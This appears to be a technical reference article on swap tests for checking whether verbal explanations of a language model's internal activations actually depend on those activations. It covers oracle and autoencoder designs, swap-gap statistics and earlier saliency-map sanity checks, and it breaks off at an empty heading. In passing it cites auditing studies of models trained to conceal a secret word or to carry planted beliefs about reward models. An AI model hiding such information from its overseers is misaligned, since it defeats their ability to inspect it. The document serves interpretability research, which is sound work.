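# Swap tests for explanations of a neural network's internal state

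## Explaining an internal state in words, and the basic swap test

A swap test checks tools that describe in words what a neural network represents internally. The tester pairs a description of one internal state with a different state, or gives the tool a different state to describe, and sees whether the result changes as it should. A description that would suit any state equally well fails the test, even if it is true. The test is needed because the newer tools are language models, which can produce a fluent, specific description from a hint of the topic or the wording of a question, without using the internal state.

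A large language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, that later layers use in their computations. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and the network that produces it is the target model. An activation depends on its token and all the tokens before it, so the activation at the last token of a paragraph can carry information about the whole paragraph, but its numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

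*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so nobody can directly check an explanation of it. A tester can still catch some errors by comparing the explanation with the text that the target model was processing. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation of an activation from a rhyme about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. But this comparison can't confirm that an explanation is correct. A statement can match the text without matching the activation, since one vector need not hold everything in the text, and a statement about what the model plans or suspects may have no counterpart in the text at all. Faithfulness, in the sense that matters for most of these tools, means agreement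 between the explanation and what the target model represents at that point.

### Two kinds of verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and writes text about it. The two main designs differ in what other input the verbalizer receives and in how training rewards the text it writes.

An activation oracle answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models for four target models, among them Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English. Suppose the target model has processed a film review and the researcher has saved three activations from layer 18. The prompt then names layer 18, has three placeholders, and asks "Is this a positive sentiment?" The review itself does not appear. Early in the oracle's own processing,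 after its second layer, the researchers add each saved activation $a$, suitably rescaled, to the oracle's internal vector $o$ at the matching placeholder:

$$o_{\text{new}} = o + \frac{\|o\|}{\|a\|}\,a$$

The fraction rescales the saved activation to the length of the vector already there, so only its direction matters. A swap changes only $a$ in this formula and keeps the layer number, the placeholders and the question the same.

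The oracle is trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions that the target model had received, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In a third group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation. The researchers know the right answers because they know the text or, in the case of the instructions, because they wrote them. The training therefore rewards correct answers, however the oracle reached them.

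There is good evidence that some of these answers do come from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had trained each version to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing method that uses the model's internals. The wording of the question "What is the secret word?" can't explain this result, because it gives no reason to prefer "moon" to "gold". Most questions that people want to ask about a model suggest more about their answers.

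A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does without a question. In the design of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the verbalizer receives a single activation $h$, scaled by a constant and put in place of one token's embedding, together with a fixed instruction to describe it in four or five snippets of text. A second model, the reconstructor, then sees only the resulting explanation $z$ and has to produce an estimate of the original vector. Both start as copies of the target model, the reconstructor keeping only the layers up to the one under study. They train together to make the average squared distance between the original and the estimate small:

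$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

$AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the reconstruction error falls and a penalty that keeps its writing from drifting too far from normal language.

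The raw loss is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$. An FVE of 0 means reconstructions from the explanations are no more accurate than that average, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. Because the researchers first scale every activation to length 1, the denominator equals $1 - \|\bar{h}\|^2$. If the average activation had length 0.6, the denominator would be 0.64, and a loss of 0.192 would give an FVE of 0.7.

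Their finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train it to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the underlying texts. After this step alone, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. A verbalizer can therefore get a fair part of the final score after training only on summaries that were written without access to any activations. The prompt for those summaries also asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops, and the researchers say that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer learns this style from the summaries, so the confident tone of an explanation that an ingredient must come next is not evidence that the verbalizer read anything from the activation.

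### Right answers from the wrong place

An explanation can be correct without coming from the activation, most obviously when it is guessed from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The researchers argue that an activation oracle, if asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, could have guessed a plausible answer from the question. Their own experiments give this worry some support, since simple rewordings of a question moved the oracles' evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. However, they trained those oracles with a minimal recipe, and a better one might make the scores less sensitive to wording.

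Leaving out the question removes that cue, but an explanation can still be correct just because it describes something common. If four out of five reviews in a test set are positive, an oracle that always answers yes when asked whether a review is positive is right 80% of the time. Similarly, an NLA can produce statements such as "formal, informative prose", which are true of a large share of text. Graders who look at explanations one at a time will mark these as correct.

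The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to deal with. Anthropic's short account of activation oracles describes a target model that represents various facts about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might make that inference itself. Its answer would be true of the user and derived from the activation, but wrong as a report of what the target model had inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same problem for NLAs, whose verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes.

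In one of their experiments, the verbalizer's knowledge overlapped with the target model's. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose developers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. The NLA's explanations sometimes named this study. The NLA's own training texts did not contain the documents, but the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held the story. The name could therefore have come from either the activation or the verbalizer's weights. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the weights alone do not produce such mentions. A swap test would check this more directly by taking an activation from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompt, putting it through the same verbalizer, and seeing whether the explanation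 still names the study.

### Swapping the activation

In the most direct form of the test, the researcher replaces the activation that goes into the verbalizer with one from another example, called the donor, and changes nothing else.

Take two short texts. One is a recipe that breaks off at "simmer the onions until soft, then add the". The other is a court report that breaks off at "the judge told both lawyers that the hearing would resume on". The target model processes each of them, and the researcher saves the activation at the last token of each, from the same layer. With the recipe activation in place, an oracle answers the question "What is this text about?" with "cooking instructions". Now the researcher puts in the court activation and asks the same question again. There are three possible outcomes:

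- The answer follows the donor: "a court hearing".
- The answer stays as it was: "cooking instructions".
- The answer becomes something else: "a weather forecast".

If the answer changes to match the donor, it depends on the activation in the right way. If it stays the same, it must have come from something that the swap left in place. That would be surprising with such a neutral question, but suppose the researcher had asked "Which dish is the writer preparing?" An oracle may well answer "onion soup" with either activation. The answer looks like a success if the researcher tests only the recipe activation. The researcher needs the court activation to see that the question was enough to produce that answer.

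If the answer changes but does not describe the donor text, the result is harder to interpret. The activation apparently affected the answer, but the oracle may have decoded the injected vector incorrectly, or the vector may have disrupted its processing. The change may also be due to chance. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample words at random from the verbalizer's predicted probabilities, so two explanations of the same activation will differ somewhat. A tester therefore needs either to do repeat runs without a swap to measure this variation, or to make the verbalizer always choose its most probable next word.

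Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) measured all three outcomes for a related problem. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, they studied whether the reasons a model writes down carry the information behind its claims. One experiment used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. They kept the claim and swapped the evidence. A small classifier that read only the model's internal states over the evidence chose the label matching the new evidence about 46% of the time, the original label about 23% of the time, and the remaining label roughly 31% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would put about a third in each group. The classifier was therefore only moderately sensitive to the evidence, and reporting the 46% alone would hide how often it chose a label that matched neither passage.

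The third outcome was rare in one case from the same paper. In a small artificial task with eight possible answers, Ananthula and Kumarappan inserted the internal states from one sequence into another. For one version of their model, the output followed the inserted states in 73.4% of 64 pairs and the host sequence in 25.0%. The remaining 1.6%, a single pair, matched neither. The researchers suspect that the insertion created a pattern unlike anything in the model's training.

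The swap test can't show whether the target model or the oracle took the final step of concluding that the user is Irish. Swapping in an activation from a user who has shown no Irish traits will change the oracle's answer in either case, because the test only detects whether the answer depends on the internal state.

### Swapping finished explanations

The researcher can also swap activations after the verbalizer has written its explanations, by pairing each explanation with an activation from another example (the donor) and having a reader score the explanations again. The reader can be a person, a judge model, or a reconstructor. An explanation with its own activation is a matched pair, and the same explanation with a donor's activation is a swapped pair.

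If the reader is a reconstructor, the squared errors for the recipe and the court report might look like this. The figures are invented, and lower is better.

| Explanation | Error against the recipe activation | Error against the court activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Recipe steps; the name of an ingredient comes next" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "Report of a court hearing; a date comes next" | 0.65 | 0.25 |
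| "Clear English prose that breaks off in mid-sentence" | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Each of the first two explanations fits its own activation much better than it fits the other activation. The last explanation is true of both texts and barely distinguishes them, but a grader who checked it against the recipe would find no fault with it. The swap gap summarizes such a table as one number, the average score of matched pairs minus the average score of swapped pairs. If the scores are errors, one first reverses their sign so that higher is better.

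This form of the test takes little compute because it reuses finished explanations. Swapping activations requires generating new text each time, and an NLA of the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built writes around 500 tokens for every activation. A hundred finished explanations, each paired with the 99 activations that are not its own, give 9,900 swapped pairs.

The result depends heavily on who or what reads the explanation. A person cannot tell by looking at a vector whether a sentence fits it, so in practice people and judge models compare the explanation with the text behind the activation. Their scores therefore measure how well the explanation fits the text. A reconstructor tests the explanation against the vector itself, but it may respond to features of the wording that mean nothing to a person. Some early training runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which did not start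 from the summaries, degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Such explanations could pass a swap test if the reconstructor were the judge. The researchers checked their finished NLAs for hidden signals of this kind by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their snippets. The FVE fell only slightly, so it is unlikely that much of the score depends on such signals.

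In either form, the test is easy when the two texts are a recipe and a court report. They differ in topic, tone, vocabulary and probable next word, and a verbalizer that picks up any one of these differences will pass. Telling a recipe that calls for butter from the same recipe with oil is much harder, so how much a pass shows depends largely on the choice of donor.

### An unsettled name

The procedure has no agreed name. Ananthula and Kumarappan use the term "counterfactual swap test" when discussing their fact-checking experiment. They also ran a related check, a "shuffled-pairing control", which pairs each written rationale with a randomly chosen claim. Accuracy in that check fell to about one in eight, the level of chance. "Mismatched explanations" would describe the exchange of finished texts just as well, and "lineup" suits a version in which the reader picks the right activation out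 of several. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same logic, without naming it, to tune how strongly they inject activations into their verbalizer. They trained it once on correct pairs of activation and summary and once on randomised pairs, and chose the strength at which the difference in final loss was largest.

Swap tests for explanations can be confused with other tests that have similar names. The SWAP test in quantum computing, described in *The SWAP test and the Hong-Ou-Mandel effect are equivalent* (2013), is a circuit for comparing two quantum states and has nothing to do with explanations. TrustSwap, which Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) present in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, exchanges the labels "high trust" and "low trust" on a fact-checker's sources and leaves the evidence unchanged. The fact-checker's stated confidence is supposed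 to change, but a change in its verdict counts as a failure. Relabelling alone changed between 4% and 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. In a swap test for an explanation of an activation, the main output is supposed to change, so a tester has to decide which parts of the output should change before looking at the results.

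## What a difference between matched and swapped scores proves

Suppose a researcher has $n$ activations, $h_1$ to $h_n$, and an explanation $z_i$ of each. A reader can give a score $s(z,h)$ to any explanation paired with any activation, and a higher score means a better fit. The swap gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(z_i,h_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} s(z_j,h_i)$$

The single sum averages over matched pairs, and the double sum averages over every pairing of an activation $i$ with the explanation of some other example $j$. For the recipe and the court report, using the negated errors as scores, matched pairs average −0.225 and swapped pairs −0.625, so the gap is 0.40. If the verbalizer had described both texts as "clear English prose that breaks off in mid-sentence", each activation would get the same score from either explanation and the gap would be zero.

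A matched score can be high because the activation is so typical that it scores well with almost any explanation, or because the explanation is so general that it scores well with almost any activation. Subtracting the swapped average removes both effects. Suppose a score is the sum of a term $a_i$ for the activation, a term $b_j$ for the explanation and a term $c_{ij}$ for the particular pairing. The $a$ and $b$ terms contribute equally to both averages and cancel, so $G$ depends only on $c$. This works only if every explanation serves as a donor equally often. If a tester uses one unusually bad explanation as the donor for all the others, the gap will partly measure how bad that explanation is.

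### Why a gap shows dependence

Imagine a verbalizer that ignores its activation and picks a text at random from a stock of plausible explanations. The explanation $z_i$ then has no more connection with $h_i$ than $z_j$ has, and the two explanations come from the same distribution. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[s(z_i,h_i)] = \mathbb{E}[s(z_j,h_i)], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[G]=0$$

If matched pairs score reliably differently from swapped pairs, the explanations and the activations are statistically dependent. This holds for any score, good or bad, as long as the judge does not know which pairs are matched. A careless judge can add noise that hides a real difference, but can't, on average, create one when the explanations are unrelated to the activations.

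However, an explanation can depend statistically on an activation that the verbalizer never used. Suppose a researcher asks "Which dish is the writer preparing?" about recipes and "When will the hearing resume?" about court reports. An oracle that answers from the question alone will write about food for the recipes and dates for the court reports, so the gap between its matched and swapped scores will be large. The tester should therefore swap only between examples that share the same question, layer number and other inputs. Within such a group, an oracle that ignores the activation again has an expected gap of zero.

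A single test can also produce a gap by luck. One check is to randomly reassign the explanations to the activations many times and compute the average score of each arrangement. If the explanations have no connection with the activations, the true arrangement is no more likely to score well than any other, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the top 1%. Five examples allow only 120 arrangements, so the true one would still have a 1 in 120 chance of scoring highest by luck.

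A hundred explanations produce 9,900 swapped pairs, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Each explanation appears in 99 of those pairs, so they are far from independent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) accounts for this by computing confidence intervals from resampled whole conversations rather than individual comparisons.

### Why a zero gap does not show independence

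Matched and swapped scores can be equal even when the explanations depend on the activations, because the judge may be unable to use the information in them. This happens if a verbalizer writes accurate explanations in Finnish and the judge knows no Finnish, or if the verbalizer detects only the tone of a text and the judge scores only its topic.

Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. Suppose an oracle always reports the sentiment of film reviews correctly and always reverses the sentiment of restaurant reviews. With equal numbers of each kind, and as many positive as negative reviews, its answers are right half the time. Answers borrowed from random donors are also right about half the time, so the overall gap is about zero. Calculated separately, the gap is about 0.5 for films and −0.5 for restaurants. The negative gap is as good a sign of dependence as the positive one, since an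 oracle has to detect the sentiment to get it wrong every time.

A positive gap between matched and swapped scores does not prove that an explanation is true. Denamganaï distinguishes an explanation's truth from its provenance, meaning which activation the verbalizer wrote it for. An explanation with the right provenance may still be false, and one written for a recipe that calls for butter may also be true of another recipe that does. Swapping always changes the provenance, but the tester has to check separately whether the swapped explanation is false.

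### A floor for reconstruction scores

When the reader is a reconstructor, a common score is the cosine between the original activation and the reconstruction. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Raw cosines can be misleading because activations from the same layer are often very similar. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, measured this similarity in Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break after the model's answer to a trivia question. At layer 25, the cosines between activations from different questions mostly lay between 0.998 and 1.000. A reconstruction at that layer could have a cosine of 0.998 with the original activation and fit most of the others just as well.

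Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects for this with a floor, the average cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h},h) - \text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Averaged over examples, the numerator is the swap gap measured by cosine, and the denominator is the largest gap possible given the floor. An average cosine of 0.90 gives a score of 0.75 if the floor is 0.60, but only 0.17 if the floor is 0.88. Dingeto's test of a released NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B gave a score of 0.84 on web text, so the NLA's reconstructions were much closer to their own activations than to others. The score is unstable when the floor is close to 1. With a floor of 0.998, a measurement error of 0.0005 in the average cosine would change the score by 0.25.

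The floor has to come from the same verbalizer and reconstructor as the matched score. Suppose activations have length 1 and their average has length 0.6. A useless NLA writes the same explanation every time and always reconstructs that average. Its reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.6 with both matched and mismatched activations, so its score is zero. But if a tester takes the floor from an NLA with perfect reconstructions, where the average cosine between mismatched pairs is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, the useless NLA scores $(0.6-0.36)/(1-0.36) = 0.375$.

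The floor-normalised score puts swapped pairs at zero. This also differs from an FVE of zero, which is the result of always guessing the average activation. Swapped explanations usually have an FVE below zero because they lead the reconstructor to a specific wrong vector. If reconstruction were perfect, swapped pairs would have an FVE of −1, because the average squared distance between two independent activations is twice the average squared distance between an activation and the mean.

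### A hundred texts on ten topics

Explanations with very little content can produce a large gap between matched and swapped scores. Suppose a verbalizer's explanations name only the topic of each text, and the test uses 100 texts, ten on each of ten topics. A reader sees one explanation and two activations, the matched one and a donor, and has to pick the matched one. The reader has to guess only when both activations come from texts on the same topic.

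With a random donor, 90 of the 99 other texts are on a different topic and make the choice easy. The other nine leave it to chance. The expected success rate is

$$\frac{90}{99}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{9}{99}=\frac{94.5}{99}\approx 95.5\%$$

If the tester picks donors only from the same topic, the success rate falls from 95.5% to 50%. The explanations are the same in both tests, so a reader who sees only the 95.5% could easily think they describe each text in detail.

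The number of candidates also affects the success rate. If the reader has to pick the matched activation out of nine candidates, eight of them from random donors, topic-only explanations succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Denamganaï prefers to count the share of wrong candidates that the right one outscores, because chance is then 50% for any number of candidates. By that measure, the topic-only explanations score 95.5% again. Both figures describe the same performance, so a success rate means little without the number of candidates and how the tester chose them.

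Both measures compare candidates within one lineup, so neither needs a fixed cutoff. Using the scores to accept or reject a single explanation does need one, and a cutoff that suits one activation may not suit another. Denamganaï notes that testing this would require a pooled comparison across conversations.

### How much information a choice can certify

Mutual information, written $I(Z;H)$, measures how much an explanation reduces uncertainty about the activation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely texts takes $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. An explanation that names one of ten equally common topics supplies $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, exactly half the information needed to identify the text.

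A lineup can give a lower bound on the mutual information. The reader sees one explanation and $K$ activations, of which one is matched and the rest are random donors, and turns the scores into probabilities. The average loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s(z,h_{\text{match}})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(z,h_k)}}\right]$$

and the InfoNCE bound, which takes its name from a loss used in contrastive machine learning, is

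$$I(Z;H)\;\geq\;\ln K - L$$

The reader starts with no idea which of the $K$ positions holds the match, an uncertainty of $\ln K$ nats. The explanation reduces this uncertainty to at most $L$ on average, so it provides at least $\ln K - L$ nats about the position. It can't provide more information about the position than it carries about the activation, so $\ln K - L$ is also a lower bound on what it carries about the activation. This bound holds for any score. An overconfident reader gets a large $L$, which can make the bound weak or even negative, but never higher than the true value.

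Since $L$ can't be less than zero, no result can certify more than $\ln K$, which is about 0.69 nats for a two-way choice. Denamganaï's lineups have nine candidates, so even their perfect results against accounts of other conversations could certify no more than $\ln 9$, about 2.2 nats. To certify 10 nats, a tester would need at least about 22,000 candidates.

The topic-only explanations carry 2.30 nats, which already exceeds the nine-way ceiling of 2.2. If the donors come from a large collection with the same ten topics, the best possible reader divides its probability equally among the candidates on the right topic. Its average loss is about 0.48 nats, so the lineup certifies 1.71 nats. A perfect explanation would certify 2.2, so a nine-way test with random donors separates it from a topic-only explanation by only about 0.5 nats.

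When donors come from the same topic, the topic no longer helps the reader, so the bound applies only to the information the explanation carries beyond the topic. That amount is zero for the topic-only explanations. A tester who wants to know about a particular detail will usually learn more from a few well-chosen donors than from thousands of random ones.

### The activation is a function of the text

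A target model with fixed weights computes the same activation each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Sampling the model's output at random does not change this, because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model processes next. If $f$ is the target model up to the chosen layer and $x$ is the text, the activation is $h=f(x)$ and the verbalizer's explanation is $V(f(x))$.

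When a swap is between different texts, a gap between matched and swapped scores can't separate facts about the model from facts about its input. A procedure that takes only the text as input, runs $f$ and $V$ on it, and prints the result will write exactly the same explanations as the verbalizer and have exactly the same swap gap against any donors. The text-only summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the NLA researchers would probably also show a large gap, because the text determines both the summary and the activation, which makes the two dependent. An oracle that recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text, which researchers call text inversion, will also follow every donor text correctly.

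Denamganaï makes a related argument about what evidence settles a claim. A reader can tell from the conversation alone whether a user asked about trademarks, but may not be able to tell what the model plans to do next. If a reader of the conversation could rule out every wrong answer in a test, the test can't show an advantage to reading activations, even if there is one. Denamganaï's own false accounts contain details absent from the conversation, so someone with the transcript could in principle have caught them, and he acknowledges that he did not run a comparison with a transcript reader. A reader of activations may do worse than a reader of the transcript if the activation lacks the relevant detail.

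To learn something about the model, the tester can keep the text the same and change the model. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations of two models on the same text, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ the explanations of them. The gap for this text is

$$G_x=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(z_A,h_A)+s(z_B,h_B)-s(z_A,h_B)-s(z_B,h_A)\right]$$

Someone who writes explanations from the text alone cannot tell the two cases apart, so their $z_A$ and $z_B$ come from the same distribution and the expected gap between matched and swapped scores is zero. A reliable gap therefore shows that the explanations depend on some difference between the models.

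### Choosing donors by what they hold constant

Denamganaï points out that the wrong candidates in a lineup determine which distinctions a message has to make. A coarse message is enough when the wrong candidates are random, but if they differ from the right one in only one detail, the message has to include that detail. The table applies this idea to donors for swap tests. The ordering is this reference's own analysis.

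| Donor | What stays the same | What a reliable gap shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random text | Target model, layer, question | The explanation depends on something that differs between texts | Topic, language or tone alone |
| A text on the same topic | Also the topic | It depends on more than the topic | Names, style, the likely next word |
| The same text with one fact changed | Everything except that fact and what follows from it | It depends on the fact or its consequences | Recovery of the changed word, whatever the target model made of it |
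| The same text in a different model | The whole text | It depends on a difference between the models | A general shift in one model's activations |

As donors become more similar in content, a pass shows that the explanation contains finer detail. Keeping the text the same and changing the model tests whether the explanation contains anything that its reader could not get from the text. A method can pass with one kind of donor and fail with another. An oracle that recovers the whole text and answers from it will distinguish a recipe that uses butter from one that uses oil, but it can fail when only the model differs. A verbalizer that adds "suspicious of the user" to every explanation of one retrained model will pass when the donor is the original model, even if its explanations don't distinguish butter from oil.

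A failure also becomes harder to interpret as the donors get closer. If an explanation does not distinguish butter from oil, the verbalizer may have missed the difference, or the activation at that token may not contain it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from activations, can help determine which is the case. Dingeto used probes on a model trained on synthetic marketplace texts, where the facts in each text are known exactly. For some facts the probes were right 55–72% of the time, while the verbalizers stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Since the probes could read these facts from the activations, much of the shortfall must be due to the verbalizers.

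Swaps between models are also harder to interpret because additional training can change how a model represents the same information. In Dingeto's experiments with small models, probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The information was still there, since fitting a simple linear adjustment between the old and new activations restored the original accuracy in all nine cases. A verbalizer could fail on a retrained model for the same reason. If its explanations of that model turn into nonsense, the change is not evidence that the two models represent different information.

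### Separating the swapped content from side effects

Every swap brings in more than the fact of interest, because the donor activation also carries traces of another text. These traces may disrupt the process that receives the activation. One solution is to add a control swap in which the donor agrees on the fact but differs in other ways.

Kumaran and colleagues used this control in a study of how a language model reports its confidence. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or has already done so by the line break after the answer. They moved activations between two runs of the target model and looked at that model's own rating, without using a verbalizer.

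The researchers replaced the activation at the line break in one run, the recipient, with the activation from the same place in another run, the donor. They paired every recipient with both a high-confidence and a low-confidence donor, and the recipients themselves had either high or low confidence, which gave four combinations. High confidence meant one of the top three ratings, and low confidence one of the bottom three. There were 400 recipients in each confidence group, but the low-confidence group had only 221 different questions, so the researchers used some more than once. They also matched donors to recipients on question and answer length, typically to within three tokens for questions and less than one for answers.

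The invented numbers below show why the same-confidence swaps matter. Each is an average change in the recipient's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | High-confidence donor | Low-confidence donor |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence recipient | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Low-confidence recipient | +0.20 | +0.05 |

The confidence of high-confidence recipients falls by 0.22 with a low-confidence donor. It also falls by 0.04 with a high-confidence donor, the control, perhaps because any disturbance tends to move an extreme rating towards the middle. The effect of the donor's confidence is the difference, 0.18. For low-confidence recipients, the same subtraction gives 0.15.

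When Kumaran and colleagues ran the experiment, low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised those of low-confidence recipients. Both shifts were larger than in the same-confidence controls. They were largest at layer 26 of 62 and did not appear when the researchers swapped the activation one token later. The same pattern appeared in later layers at the final colon of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. These results are good evidence that the state at the line break influences the rating in the direction of the donor's confidence.

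The result was less clear in some other settings. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model that chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, the effect appeared mainly when the recipient had low confidence and the donor had high confidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice question set, Gemma showed only a statistically non-significant trend in that direction. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models' heavy use of high ratings may explain the imbalance.

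They also conclude that the swap rules out content that merely correlates with confidence, which seems too strong. Low-confidence donors are likely to come from harder questions, on more obscure subjects, with more wrong answers, and the researchers matched donors on length but not on any of these. If the line break held only a measure of how obscure the subject was, and later layers turned this into a rating, the swaps could give the same results. A separate experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers shifted the model's confidence by adding a vector built only from correctly answered questions, so correctness can't explain that effect, though difficulty could still contribute to it.

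The same control works for verbalizers. Suppose an oracle calls a film review positive, and the tester wants to know whether the answer depends on the sentiment. The tester should swap in the activation of a negative review and, separately, that of a different positive review. If the answer changes in 70% of cases with negative donors and in 10% with positive donors, then 60 percentage points are due to the sentiment or to something correlated with it.

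A tester can also reduce side effects by swapping less. In the fact-checking experiment of Ananthula and Kumarappan, the standard swap replaces the evidence and may replace the claim too. A classifier could then predict the new label by reading the new claim. The earlier figure of 46% comes from their matched counterfactuals, which keep the claim. They compared the two swaps on classifiers that read GPT-2's internal states over different parts of the input:

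| States the classifier reads | New label, standard swap | New label, matched swap | Original label, standard swap | Original label, matched swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | .462 | .458 | .266 | .234 |
| Claim only | .296 | .338 | .452 | .460 |

The evidence-only classifier chose the new label almost equally often in both tests. Ananthula and Kumarappan say this confirms that it reads the evidence. But if the evidence comes before the claim in the input, as their description suggests, the states over the evidence can't contain anything about the claim, so the two rates should agree whether or not the classifier reads the evidence. Its preference for the new label over the original one is a better sign that it does. A rate of 46% is also about as high as one could expect, since this classifier is right only 44% of the time on ordinary examples, where it is hard to judge whether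 a passage supports a claim without seeing the claim.

For the claim-only classifier, Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that the unchanged claim "anchors" the prediction and makes it less sensitive to the evidence. Their results do not support this. The classifier chose the new label more often when the claim stayed the same (.338 against .296), while the share of original labels hardly changed. The increase came mostly from cases in which it had chosen neither label. The increase may also be due to chance. All the rates in the table are multiples of .002, which would fit 500 test pairs, and with that many pairs the difference of .042 is only about 1.4 standard errors. In both tests, however, the claim-only classifier chose the original label more often than the new one. It can respond to new evidence because the states over the claim also draw on the text before the claim. Yet for a second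 model, which they trained from scratch, Ananthula and Kumarappan list the matched test as not applicable to the claim-only classifier because, they say, it does not read the evidence tokens.

In that second model, a classifier that read the states over the full sequence was right 99.0% of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute this accuracy to clues in the claim rather than to the evidence, but the matched test is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The classifier chose the new label 98.2% of the time even though the claim had not changed, and clues in the claim alone would have led it to the original label. It may have used the evidence and the claim together, or it may have read something else that changed along with the evidence. The sequence ends with the label itself, so if the classifier's input included that token, it could have copied the answer. Repeating the matched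 swap with the label token removed would show whether the result depended on that token.

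## Earlier versions of the test for saliency maps and neuron descriptions

Years before the first activation oracles, researchers tested saliency maps by keeping the input fixed and changing the model. A saliency map is an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. By 2018 there were many competing ways to compute these maps, and people often judged them by how convincing they looked.

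Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not judge a map by how it looks. In the first, the researcher computes a map for a trained classifier, replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. In the second, the researcher compares the trained classifier's map with one from a classifier of the same design trained on shuffled labels. That classifier can memorise its training images (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on them), but it does no better than chance on new ones. If the map hardly changes in either test, it can't depend much on what the classifier learned.

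They tried the first test on Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one experiment they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and in another they randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained.

| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
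| Gradient | How much the class score would change with a small change in each pixel | Large change |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer | Large change |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost none |
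| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the image | Depends on the measure |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the choice of score. With these two methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, because the image is one of the factors in the product. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But the signs, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, were scrambled, and the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

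### The edge-detector comparison

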